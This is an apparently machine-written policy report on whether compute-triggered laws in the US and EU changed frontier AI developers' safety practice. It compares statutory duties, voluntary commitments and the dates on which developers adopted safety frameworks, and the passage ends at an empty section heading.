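# Whether compute-triggered legal duties changed frontier AI developers' safety practice

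## The legal duties, the voluntary commitments before them, and what would count as change

Since 2023, lawmakers in the United States and the European Union have written safety rules for the companies that build the largest AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These general-purpose models write, program and answer questions on almost any subject. Lawmakers worry that the most capable models could help someone make a biological weapon or carry out a cyberattack, or could escape their developers' control. The starting point for deciding which developers a rule covers is the amount of computation used to train a model. A developer whose model exceeds a set threshold may have to, for example, publish a safety policy, assess severe risks, or report dangerous incidents to a government office.

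Many of these developers had already voluntarily promised to do much of what the laws require, so the effect of the laws is hard to see. If a company published a safety policy in 2023, and a law that took effect in 2026 requires one, the policy on the company's website in 2026 shows that the company complies but almost nothing about what the law changed.

### Training compute as a trigger

A model consists largely of parameters, numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the model predicts its training data well. Each adjustment requires arithmetic. A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and a model's training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train it. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in a George Washington University law journal, compares this total to the distance a car has travelled. Chip speed is a separate quantity, measured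 in operations per second.

Developers often keep the total to themselves, but anyone who knows a model's size and the amount of text it trained on can estimate it. Text enters a model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, a typical language model performs about two operations per parameter to make its prediction, and about four more per parameter to work out how to correct itself. That gives a rule of thumb: training compute is roughly 6 × parameters × tokens. For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

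6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

This model's training compute is more than three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but only about a third of the American thresholds of 10^26. Its developer would have to train it on about 42 trillion tokens, or make it larger, before any of the state laws applied.

The rule of thumb covers only the first and longest stage of training, but the laws also count later stages. The EU AI Act counts everything that serves to enhance the model before release, including fine-tuning and the generation of artificial training data. California's statute counts the original run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, notes that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the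 initial training. The law journal article points out that there is no agreed standard for measuring training compute. A developer near the line therefore has some room for judgement about which side it is on.

Compute is a useful trigger for legal duties because a developer can calculate it before training starts, a regulator can check it afterwards, and models trained with more of it tend to be more capable. Training runs of this size are also too expensive for universities and small companies, so the rule doesn't affect them. But compute is only a rough guide to danger, and it becomes less reliable over time. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* cites estimates that better algorithms contribute the equivalent of a doubling of compute about every nine months, so models below a fixed threshold eventually match the capabilities of earlier models above it. The article recommends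 treating a threshold as a filter that prompts a closer look.

Few models exceed the compute thresholds. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine sets of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), cites a count by the research group Epoch AI. In May 2026, Epoch AI listed three models above the American threshold of 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. These are outside estimates. Developers' own totals, including all the later training that the statutes count, may well put more models over the American threshold.

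### Five sets of duties

| Law | Threshold | Main duties | Starting date | Enforceable from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (US, 2023) | 10^26 FLOP; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Report training activity, protection of the model and safety test results to the federal government | Within 90 days of October 30, 2023 | Once the Commerce Department imposed the duty, under the Defense Production Act; order revoked January 20, 2025 |
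| EU AI Act, with its Code of Practice | 10^25 FLOP, or designation by the AI Office | Evaluate the model, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | August 2, 2025 | August 2, 2026 |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 FLOP; heavier duties also need revenue above $500 million | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports, whistleblower protection | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2026 |
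| RAISE Act (New York) | As in California | Safety framework, transparency reports, incident reports within 72 hours, registration | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | As in California | As in New York, plus whistleblower protection and a yearly independent audit | January 1, 2027; framework and audit January 1, 2028 | The same dates |

The 2023 federal order directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from any company that was developing, or showed an intent to develop, a model above the threshold (Federal Register, 2023). The company had to describe its training plans and how it protected them. It also had to report who held the model's weights (the trained parameters, which a thief could copy and run), how it guarded them, and how the model performed in red-team tests, in which testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour. Until the federal standards agency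 NIST wrote guidance for such tests, the company had to report the results of any tests it had conducted on a list of dangers that included biological weapons and self-replication. Under that wording, a company that had run no such tests had no results to report.

The EU AI Act entered into force in 2024. It requires technical documentation and a copyright policy for models trained with more than 10^23 FLOP, and adds the four duties in the table for those above 10^25. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can apply those four duties to a smaller model by designating it. A developer must notify the AI Office within two weeks of reaching the 10^25 threshold, or of learning that a model will reach it.

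The Act states its four duties broadly and leaves the detail to a Code of Practice, published in 2025, which developers may sign to show that they comply. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) explains that a signatory must give the AI Office a safety framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. More than two dozen companies had signed by December 2025. Bengio and colleagues' list of signatories includes Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, but not Meta. The Code also calls for outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already considered safe enough or the developer cannot find qualified people.

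The European duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine developers for breaching them until August 2026. Models already on the European market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply. If developers respond mainly to the threat of fines, their behaviour should have changed more around August 2026 than around August 2025.

### California's two attempts

California's first bill would have regulated developers' work much more closely than anything now in force. SB 1047, by State Senator Scott Wiener, covered models above 10^26 FLOP that cost more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis of the later bill, lists SB 1047's requirements. Before training a model, a developer would have had to guard against intruders, be able to shut the model down completely, and take reasonable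 measures to prevent critical harm. Before release, it would have had to assess whether the model could cause such harm, and it could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Outside auditors would have checked compliance. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to find out whether their customers meant to train a covered model.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting mainly to its trigger. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might turn out to be as dangerous as the large ones, so a law based on size could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill did not take into account whether anyone used a system in a high-risk setting. He did not oppose regulation itself, writing that "Safety protocols must be adopted", and he convened a group of academics, who favoured transparency and incident reporting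 in their June 2025 report.

SB 53, also by Wiener, followed those recommendations, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists what the new bill dropped from the first: the shutdown capability, all requirements that applied before training, the yearly audits, and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. Amendments in the legislature narrowed the bill further by removing an audit duty that would have started in 2030, raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million, and replacing public disclosures about models in internal use with confidential summaries. Anthropic supported the bill, while several industry associations opposed it or asked for changes. Oddly, given the veto message, the bill kept its compute threshold. The state's Department of Technology must now recommend each year whether to change it.

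The resulting law, reproduced in full in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two tiers. Some duties apply to every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained or begun to train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP. The others apply only to large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Commentators sometimes merge the two tiers. CSIS, for instance, describes the law as covering only developers with revenue above $500 million.

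| Subject | Compute alone is enough | Revenue above $500 million also needed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Write, publish, implement and comply with one; review it yearly; publish material changes, with a justification, within 30 days |
| Transparency report at a model's release | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions, website and a way to make contact | Summaries of catastrophic-risk assessments and their results, and the extent of outside evaluators' involvement |
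| Models in internal use | No duty | Send summaries of risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services (OES), by default every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report to OES within 15 days; alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | No further duty |
| Public statements | No materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The same for statements about following its own framework |
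| Staff who work on these risks | No retaliation for reporting dangers; clear notice of their rights | An anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates |
| Civil penalties for breaking the safety and reporting rules | None | Yes, through a suit by the state attorney general |

"Catastrophic risk" here means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control.

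The law centres on the framework duty. The statute lists ten topics that a framework must address, from the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities to the security of its weights, but sets no standard for any of them. In the Assembly committee's summary, developers have to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risks, so a thin framework could comply. But once a large developer has published its framework, breaking it is a breach of state law, whereas before 2026 it was mainly an embarrassment. The developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes the new version with a reason. A cautious legal department can therefore lower the company's exposure either by making sure that staff follow the framework more closely or by putting less in it.

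New York and Illinois built on California's text. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025 with a memorandum saying that it needed amending. The amended version, which she signed on March 27, 2026, is much closer to SB 53, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It omits an earlier version's ban on deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, as *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains, so some details are still undecided.

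The Illinois act, by contrast, is the first in the country to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in July 2026. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that the auditor has access to unredacted documents and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied and how well its internal controls work. But the audits start only in 2028, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Public Act 104-0538* sets the same starting date for the framework duty. Neither state's duties had begun by December 2026, so any changes these two laws had caused by then came from developers anticipating them.

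### What developers had already promised

In July 2023 seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made voluntary commitments at the White House. They promised to have their models tested internally and externally before release, to protect unreleased model weights, to share information about risks with governments and one another, to make it easier for outsiders to report vulnerabilities, and to publish what their models could and could not do. The executive order, issued three months later, required reports on subjects including testing and the protection of weights. These companies had already committed to both, so the order added an obligation to tell the government about them.

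The second round came at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers from several countries signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, though CSIS counts 20 signatories. They agreed to publish a safety framework for their most capable models, to manage risks throughout development and deployment, and to withhold any model whose risks they judged unacceptable.

Such a voluntary framework is a company's own policy for severe risks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy or OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Bengio and colleagues compared a dozen frameworks and found that they share the same core elements. Each covers a set of dangers, usually chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and advanced autonomous behaviour by the model. For each danger, the framework sets capability thresholds, calls for tests of whether a model has reached them,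 and specifies the response if it has. In OpenAI's framework, a model with "High" capability in biology needs safeguards and security controls, and at "Critical" OpenAI halts further development until its safeguards meet a stricter standard. Bengio and colleagues call such rules if-then commitments. The frameworks differ considerably in how often developers must test, how much margin they leave below a threshold, and how drastic the response is.

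Like the commitments in this list, SB 53 covers thresholds, mitigations, a review before deployment, and security for the weights. California's legislators wrote in the statute's opening findings that the major developers had already made such frameworks "an industry best practice", but that not all developers reported consistently or in enough detail. The pledges were also not binding. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) observes that companies revise them unilaterally, and Bengio and colleagues cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier pledges unevenly.

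Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments required companies to report incidents to a state office by a deadline, submit regular summaries about models used only by their own staff, or protect employees who spoke up, as the statute does. If developers now do these things in the form the statute prescribes, the law is probably the reason. That inference is much weaker for published frameworks, because the earlier pledges included a similar commitment.

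After comparing state, international and industry rules, CSIS concludes that the most demanding bills failed while modest ones "that mirror industrial practice have become law". It also argues that laws and company policies evolved together. The same few companies commented on every draft, and some of the same experts worked on both the European Code and the Californian report. The political process removed many of the provisions that would have forced visible changes, such as the ban on releasing models with unreasonable risks, and kept those that required the least change from the leading developers. Compliance at those companies should therefore be high and changes small, which makes the laws' effect hard to measure there. Any larger changes should appear at developers that had promised little.

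### Added effect, relabelled practice and levels of change

A law's added effect is the difference between what developers did under it and what they would have done without it. Nobody can observe the latter, so every estimate uses a substitute, such as the same company's earlier conduct or the conduct of a company the law doesn't cover.

The most common false positive is relabelled practice, which is something a developer already did and later presented as compliance. SB 53 deliberately makes this easy, because a developer can meet the transparency duty by including the required information in its system card, the report on abilities, tests and safeguards that many developers already published with new models. A compliance framework, which a developer publishes or files because the law requires one, may also repeat an existing voluntary policy under a new title.

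A law can also have an added effect without any visible change, if it stops a company from dropping a practice it would otherwise have dropped. Competition gives developers reasons to test less and release sooner, so a law could have worked even if nothing changed in 2026. The effect can also be negative, as when a company weakens a policy because the policy has become enforceable.

Change can happen at four levels:

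- **Documents:** what a developer publishes or files.
- **Internal processes:** who reviews a model, who has to approve what, and how staff can raise an alarm.
- **Tests:** which dangers the developer looks for, how thoroughly, and with what outside help.
- **Decisions:** whether to train a model, hold it back or release it.

A change at one level need not reach the next. For example, a developer that has to send OES summaries of the risks from models in internal use has at first only added a document. Its process changes if somebody has to sign the summary and starts asking questions. Its tests change if it finds it has nothing to summarise and begins testing models before its own engineers get them. Its decisions change if a bad result ever keeps a model from those engineers. Outsiders can see documents easily but the other levels only in part, so there is most evidence about the changes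 that matter least for safety. The laws also emphasise documents. Most of SB 53 concerns what developers write down and submit, and it never forbids a release outright, although it does bind a large developer to its own framework, including any promise to withhold dangerous models.

### Other reasons developers may have changed

Several other things in 2025 and 2026 could have changed developers' conduct without the law, the most important being that models became more capable. The voluntary frameworks call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches a threshold, so better models alone should lead to more testing and protection. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons. No American threshold law was in force for most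 of that year, and the European duties began in August. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos from general release because of its ability to find software vulnerabilities. SB 53 was in force by then, but according to CSIS no authority could have compelled the decision.

Publicized incidents may also explain changes in safety practice. In 2025, AI companies reported that criminals and government-linked groups had used AI tools in real cyberattacks. These reports gave developers commercial and reputational reasons to tighten their safeguards.

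Twelve companies published or updated a safety framework in 2025, but those that had signed the Seoul commitments had a voluntary pledge to meet regardless of the law. After Mythos, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluate their models before release, as Anthropic and OpenAI already did. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, aims to expand voluntary national security oversight of advanced models without formal licensing. Any increase in pre-release testing in late 2026 could therefore come from these agreements as easily as from a statute.

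The effects of these laws are hard to separate because the laws arrived almost together. Within thirteen months, the Code of Practice appeared, the European duties began, SB 53 took effect and the Commission gained its power to fine, while New York and Illinois prepared their own laws. If a company writes one framework to satisfy both the EU and California, its framework does not show which law it would have obeyed alone. A company that expects a law may also act early, either to be ready or to persuade lawmakers that the law is unnecessary. SB 1047, for example, was before the California legislature when the Seoul commitments were signed. A framework that predates a statute is therefore only weak evidence that the statute had no influence on it.

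These explanations predict somewhat different things. If capability drives change, new safeguards should follow test results, largely regardless of legal dates. If a law drives change, new safeguards should cluster around its dates, use its categories and appear mainly at the developers it covers. The natural test would compare developers just above a compute threshold with developers just below it, but there are too few of either. The comparison would also be confounded, because lawmakers chose compute for its link to capability. The developers above the threshold also have the most capable models, and most of them had already made voluntary commitments.

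In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues judged it "too early to assess in detail" how the new requirements would affect risk management or actual risks. SB 53 had been in effect for about a month, and the Commission could not yet fine anyone. More evidence has appeared since, but of the five sets of duties, only the 2023 federal reporting requirement has both begun and ended.

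## The federal reporting duty of 2023 to 2025 and its repeal

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023, and President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. Its reporting duty is the only one of the duties that allows a comparison of developers' conduct before, during and after it applied. If the duty had made companies test their models more or guard them better, some of that work should have lapsed when the duty ended. Work that continued is harder to interpret, because a company may keep up a practice that the duty prompted, either out of habit or for a new reason.

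### A power to ask questions

The order required companies to report their training plans, their security for model weights and their red-team results. A further clause of *Executive Order 14110* (2023), as printed in the Federal Register, covered hardware. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a sufficiently well-connected computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second had to report where it was and how much computing power it had. Running at full capacity, such a cluster would reach the order's model threshold in

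10^26 operations ÷ 10^20 operations per second = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days.

In practice, chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so a month is a more realistic estimate. Through the hardware clause, the government could learn who was able to cross the model threshold before anyone did.

The legal authority came from the Defense Production Act of 1950. Presidents routinely use it to oversee companies for national security purposes, and Trump used it during the COVID-19 pandemic to increase production of critical supplies (Roll Call, *Biden compels AI companies to share safety data*, 2023). The Act also lets the president demand reports, inspect records and take sworn testimony. Using it let the administration act without waiting for Congress, but the administration had to present AI safety as a matter of defence supply. When the Commerce Department proposed a permanent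 rule in the Federal Register (2024), it argued that makers of military equipment would build these models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure. The choice of statute "stirred some controversy", according to the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

White House officials described the duty as more than an information request. Carrier Management (2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and that companies had to meet that bar. But the duty set no safety standard for release, so a company that reported an alarming test result had complied and could release the model the next day.

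### One survey and an unfinished rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey on January 26, 2024, to companies it had identified as developing or planning such models, so the duty was in operation for just under a year. Also on January 26, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said that companies would have to share safety data "every time they train a new large language model", a much broader description than the order's threshold supports. Her words come from a tracker of the order's implementation by Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI. Stanford HAI looked for public proof of each step and rated this one only "in progress", partly because the department had not disclosed which companies had to comply.

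The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", which a single survey could not provide. In September 2024 the bureau proposed quarterly reporting, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024) called the earlier survey a pilot. Under the proposal, a company would have had to notify the bureau each quarter if it was carrying out a training run above 10^26 FLOP or planned one within six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row. Companies that failed to comply would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI*.

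The bureau estimated that the rule would take all new respondents together 5,000 hours a year, and that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds. With 15 companies, that is about 330 hours each, or two months of one employee's time, so officials evidently treated the burden as paperwork.

The comment period closed in October 2024. The rule was still a proposal in November, according to AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), and the department never finalized it. Trump revoked the underlying order on his first day back in office. The revocation "immediately halts" the order's main safety and transparency requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). In practice, the first compute-triggered duty consisted of one questionnaire,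 as far as the public record shows.

### What the government received

In October 2024, the White House's *Key AI Accomplishments* (2024) reported that companies had notified the Commerce Department of their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. It did not mention the security of model weights, which the order also covered, though the omission may mean nothing. It also did not include the number of companies, their names or any findings. The Defense Production Act prohibits officials from publishing such submissions unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defence, so outsiders cannot tell how thorough the reports were.

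It is also unclear which models the red-team results concerned, because no released model was known to have crossed the general threshold. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) found that by July 2024 no developer had officially reported a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, although outside researchers estimated that one biological model had passed the lower threshold of 10^23. In September the bureau wrote that the general threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". Any company that intended to train a model above the threshold had to report, so the results most likely came from companies with such plans and concerned the smaller models they already had.

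xAI's Grok 3 was the first model in Epoch AI's data with estimated training compute above 10^26 FLOP (*How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?*, 2025). xAI released it in February 2025, the month after the repeal. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) cites estimates that two models had exceeded the threshold by April. These estimates are imprecise near the threshold. For example, Epoch AI speculatively estimates 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, but considers anything from half to twice the threshold probable. An earlier model could have crossed the threshold without outsiders noticing.

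This timing makes the repeal a much weaker test of the duty's effect. No model above the threshold is known to have been released while the duty stood, so there is no earlier group to compare with later releases. The duty did cover preparation, however. Developers release models some time after training them, so xAI almost certainly did most of Grok 3's training while the order was in force, and it would have owed the government a report on its plans and its security. xAI was not among the seven companies that made the White House commitments of July 2023, so a legal duty could have changed more there than at OpenAI or Anthropic. It is not publicly known whether xAI filed a report or changed anything in order to write one.

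### New tests or existing results

As worded, the duty required companies only to report results they already had. Once NIST had written its guidance on red-teaming, a company would have had to report its performance in tests based on that guidance. This comes closer to prescribing a test but still doesn't require anyone to run one. The proposed quarterly rule took the same approach.

*Training Compute Thresholds* nevertheless argues that the duty pushed companies strongly towards testing and security, because a company with nothing to report would "appear irresponsible to the regulator". This is plausible, since leaving a mandatory question about biological weapons blank is awkward and someone at the company has to sign off on it. The pressure would have been strongest on a developer that did little testing and weakest on the seven companies that had made commitments to the White House.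 Roll Call described the order as codifying those commitments, and most of what the seven reported was probably work they were already doing.

No public evidence shows that the survey's questions pressured companies to change their safety practice, so the argument that they would is still a prediction. The administration listed the types of information it had received but did not identify any test a company ran, or any safeguard a company added, because of the survey.

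### What continued after the repeal

Testing for dangerous capabilities continued after the repeal. Bengio and colleagues report that some companies added safeguards in 2025 after inconclusive tests for biological weapons, the first danger on the order's list. At these companies, at least, testing did not depend on a federal duty to report the results.

OpenAI and Anthropic also kept publishing system cards after the repeal, releasing them with GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. xAI released Grok 3 without one, but it had also released Grok 2 without one in August 2024, while the order was in force. The repeal had no obvious effect on whether developers published system cards, but this is weak evidence about the duty's effect because the order required only confidential reports.

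The voluntary testing agreements are more informative. The order had prompted the Commerce Department to create the US AI Safety Institute, which signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before release. By October it had completed one such test, according to the Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*. The agreements gave government testers access to the models themselves, which the compulsory reports did not. Because the agreements were separate from the reporting duty, they did not end with it. The Trump administration kept the institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. After the Mythos episode, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI also let CAISI test their models.

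Government testing before release therefore grew from two developers to five while no federal duty was in force. This counts against the idea that companies cooperate only when the law compels them. It also suggests that the order's most lasting contribution was an office with staff who could test models. Companies kept using that office after the repeal, and without the order it might not have existed for them to sign agreements with. OpenAI has proposed strengthening CAISI as the government's main evaluator of frontier models, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), though as part of a package that would also override state laws.

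Trump's order of June 2026 asks developers to voluntarily disclose "covered frontier models" to the government before public release, as WilmerHale's *New Executive Order Addressing Early Government Access to Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains. The final version gives the government less time to assess a model than the 90 days proposed in an earlier outline, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). Trump's order seeks access to the models themselves, which Biden's mandatory reporting of information did not give the government.

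It is unclear how voluntary this cooperation is. The business news site PYMNTS reported that the White House "went much further" than the voluntary process before the June order had been implemented. Industry representatives said they feared one-off licensing decisions and were wary of pressing the White House for answers in case it responded with export controls. A developer that agrees to testing may therefore be responding to the threat of government action, even though no statute requires the tests.

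### Changes that would have left no trace

The comparison is least informative about security. The order required companies to report how they protected their training runs and weights, and having to describe a weakness might well have led a company to fix it. But a company that tightened its security in 2024, or relaxed it in 2025, had no duty to tell the public. Changes to internal reviews were also hidden from the public. A lawyer who read the red-team results before the company sent them to the government may have asked useful questions, and may have stopped asking them in February 2025, but outsiders would not have seen either change.

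The Republican Party's platform had promised the repeal in July 2024, six months after the survey went out, so companies had little reason to build lasting procedures around the duty. A permanent rule with quarterly deadlines and penalties might have changed safety practice more, so this case tests only a weak and short-lived version of compulsory reporting.

The EU AI Act's duties for the largest models were due to begin in August 2025, so a company that expected to answer similar questions from EU regulators had good reason to keep its testing programme running after the US reporting duty ended. Signatories to the Seoul commitments faced an even earlier deadline, because their safety frameworks were due by the Paris AI summit of February 2025, three weeks after the order was repealed.

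## When each developer adopted a safety framework

The dates of the frameworks offer a simple test of whether companies wrote them to keep the Seoul pledge or because of legislation. If the pledge was the reason, first versions should cluster around its voluntary deadline, the Paris summit of February 10 and 11, 2025. If it was legislation, more should have appeared around August 2025, when the EU duties began, or January 2026, when SB 53 took effect.

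METR, a nonprofit that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, maintains the standard list of developers with published safety frameworks. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve developers and records which of nine elements each framework contains, such as capability thresholds or conditions for halting development. Zhu's *Silent Revision* (2026) collects every public version of the same twelve companies' frameworks. The table compares Zhu's dates with the Seoul pledge of May 21, 2024, and the two dates when legal duties began, and shows whether each company later signed the EU's Code of Practice.

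| Developer | First public version | Days from Seoul pledge | Days before EU duties | Days before SB 53 | Signed the Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 19, 2023 | 245 before | 683 | 835 | Yes |
| OpenAI | December 18, 2023 | 155 before | 593 | 745 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | May 17, 2024 | 4 before | 442 | 594 | Yes (Google) |
| Naver | June 17, 2024 | 27 after | 411 | 563 | No |
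| Magic | July 2, 2024 | 42 after | 396 | 548 | No |
| Meta | February 3, 2025 | 258 after | 180 | 332 | No |
| G42 | February 6, 2025 | 261 after | 177 | 329 | No |
| Microsoft | February 8, 2025 | 263 after | 175 | 327 | Yes |
| Amazon | February 9, 2025 | 264 after | 174 | 326 | Yes |
| xAI | February 10, 2025 (draft) | 265 after | 173 | 325 | Safety chapter only |
| Cohere | February 11, 2025 | 266 after | 172 | 324 | Yes |
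| NVIDIA | February 17, 2025 | 272 after | 166 | 318 | No |

All twelve companies published their first safety frameworks at least five months before the EU duties began and at least ten months before SB 53 took effect.

### What a date can show

A framework that appeared before anyone could foresee a legal duty must have had other causes. One that appeared just before or after a legal deadline was probably a response to the law, especially if the company had already missed a voluntary deadline. A duty can't directly explain a framework from a company it doesn't cover, although such a company may expect to cross the threshold later or may have customers who ask for a safety policy.

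It is hard to tell when a duty became foreseeable. Anthropic is the easiest case. It published its policy six weeks before President Biden signed the 2023 executive order, having developed it with METR, which had introduced the idea of such policies that year. European lawmakers were already rewriting the AI Act to cover general-purpose models, so Anthropic could expect regulation of some kind, but none of the five sets of duties existed yet. OpenAI published its framework seven weeks after the order, which required developers to report to the government but not to adopt a framework.

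Google DeepMind published its framework four days before the Seoul pledge, which Google signed. CSIS thinks the pledge probably came out of negotiations with AI companies in the preceding weeks, so Google very likely knew about it in advance. The earlier date therefore doesn't show that the pledge had no influence on the framework. Statutes give companies much more warning than this, because legislatures debate bills in public.

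Two of the early adopters, the South Korean internet company Naver and the coding-model start-up Magic, are smaller companies. Epoch AI's list of models above the American threshold includes none from either. Magic published its policy seven months before it joined the Seoul pledge, which MLex (2025) reported it did on February 7, 2025, along with NVIDIA and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Neither the pledge nor a threshold law obliged Magic to write its policy.

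The founder of SaferAI, a risk management organisation, said in a talk that his group had co-written the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company (Campos (2025), in *The EU Code of Practice*). Frameworks were therefore spreading partly through a small community of specialists who advised both companies and governments.

### Seven frameworks in fifteen days

Seven of the twelve companies published their frameworks between February 3 and February 17, 2025. If the twelve dates had been spread evenly over the 27 months from Anthropic's policy to METR's December 2025 census, about 0.2 of them would have fallen in any fifteen-day period. These companies had a common reason to publish then, and the Seoul pledge is the obvious candidate. By the end of the Paris summit, ten of the sixteen original signatories named in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) had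 published a framework, if xAI's draft counts. NVIDIA published its framework ten days after signing the pledge.

In February 2025, only the Seoul pledge called for a published framework by a near date. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice give their frameworks to the AI Office, not to the public, and the Commission did not publish the final Code until July 10, so a company writing mainly for the AI Office had good reason to wait. The companies may still have been preparing for European law instead, since the AI Act was already in force in February and its duties were less than six months away.

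American law is an even less likely cause. The seven frameworks appeared when legal pressure on developers in the United States was unusually weak, after the veto of SB 1047 and the repeal of the federal reporting duty.

The dates show which deadline the companies were trying to meet, but not why they accepted it. Some may have signed partly to head off legislation.

The pledge also led more companies to publish a safety framework than to comply fully. The Midas Project (2025), a nonprofit that monitors AI companies' promises, found that most signatories had not fully met the commitment. It named Meta and xAI, which had both published frameworks by then, and Mistral, which had not.

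### Who signed the Code of Practice

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) gives the official list of signatories. Six of the twelve developers signed in full. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter and must show by other means that it meets the Act's transparency and copyright duties. The chapter it signed is the one that calls for a safety framework, so xAI counts as a full signatory here. The other five developers are not on the list.

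Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that Meta had declined to sign the EU code of practice and that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Given those incentives, a signature is poor evidence that a company supports safety rules.

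Meta's case doesn't show what a large developer does without the law, because the Act applies to companies whether or not they sign the Code. Those that don't sign must demonstrate compliance some other way, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Meta had also published its framework five months before the Code existed.

METR's census shows little difference between the frameworks of companies that signed the Code in full and those of companies that stayed out. The six full signatories' frameworks contain an average of 8.0 of METR's nine elements, and the other five companies' contain 7.0. Cohere signed in full with a framework that has four of the elements, while Meta and G42 stayed out and have all nine. METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. Most of the frameworks also predate the Code, so the averages reflect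 what sort of company signed and can't be used to measure the effect of signing.

Mistral, the French developer, signed the Seoul pledge in May 2024, missed the Paris deadline, and still had no public framework when METR compiled its December 2025 census. But it signed the Code in full. If Mistral has since given the AI Office a framework, the law achieved what a public promise and public criticism had not. Only the AI Office would have the document, so outsiders might not be able to see the clearest effect of the European duties on adoption. Mistral's signature doesn't prove that it has filed a framework, because the duty applies only to models that the Act treats as posing systemic risk, and the Commission lets companies without such a model sign the safety chapter.

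### Developers without a public framework

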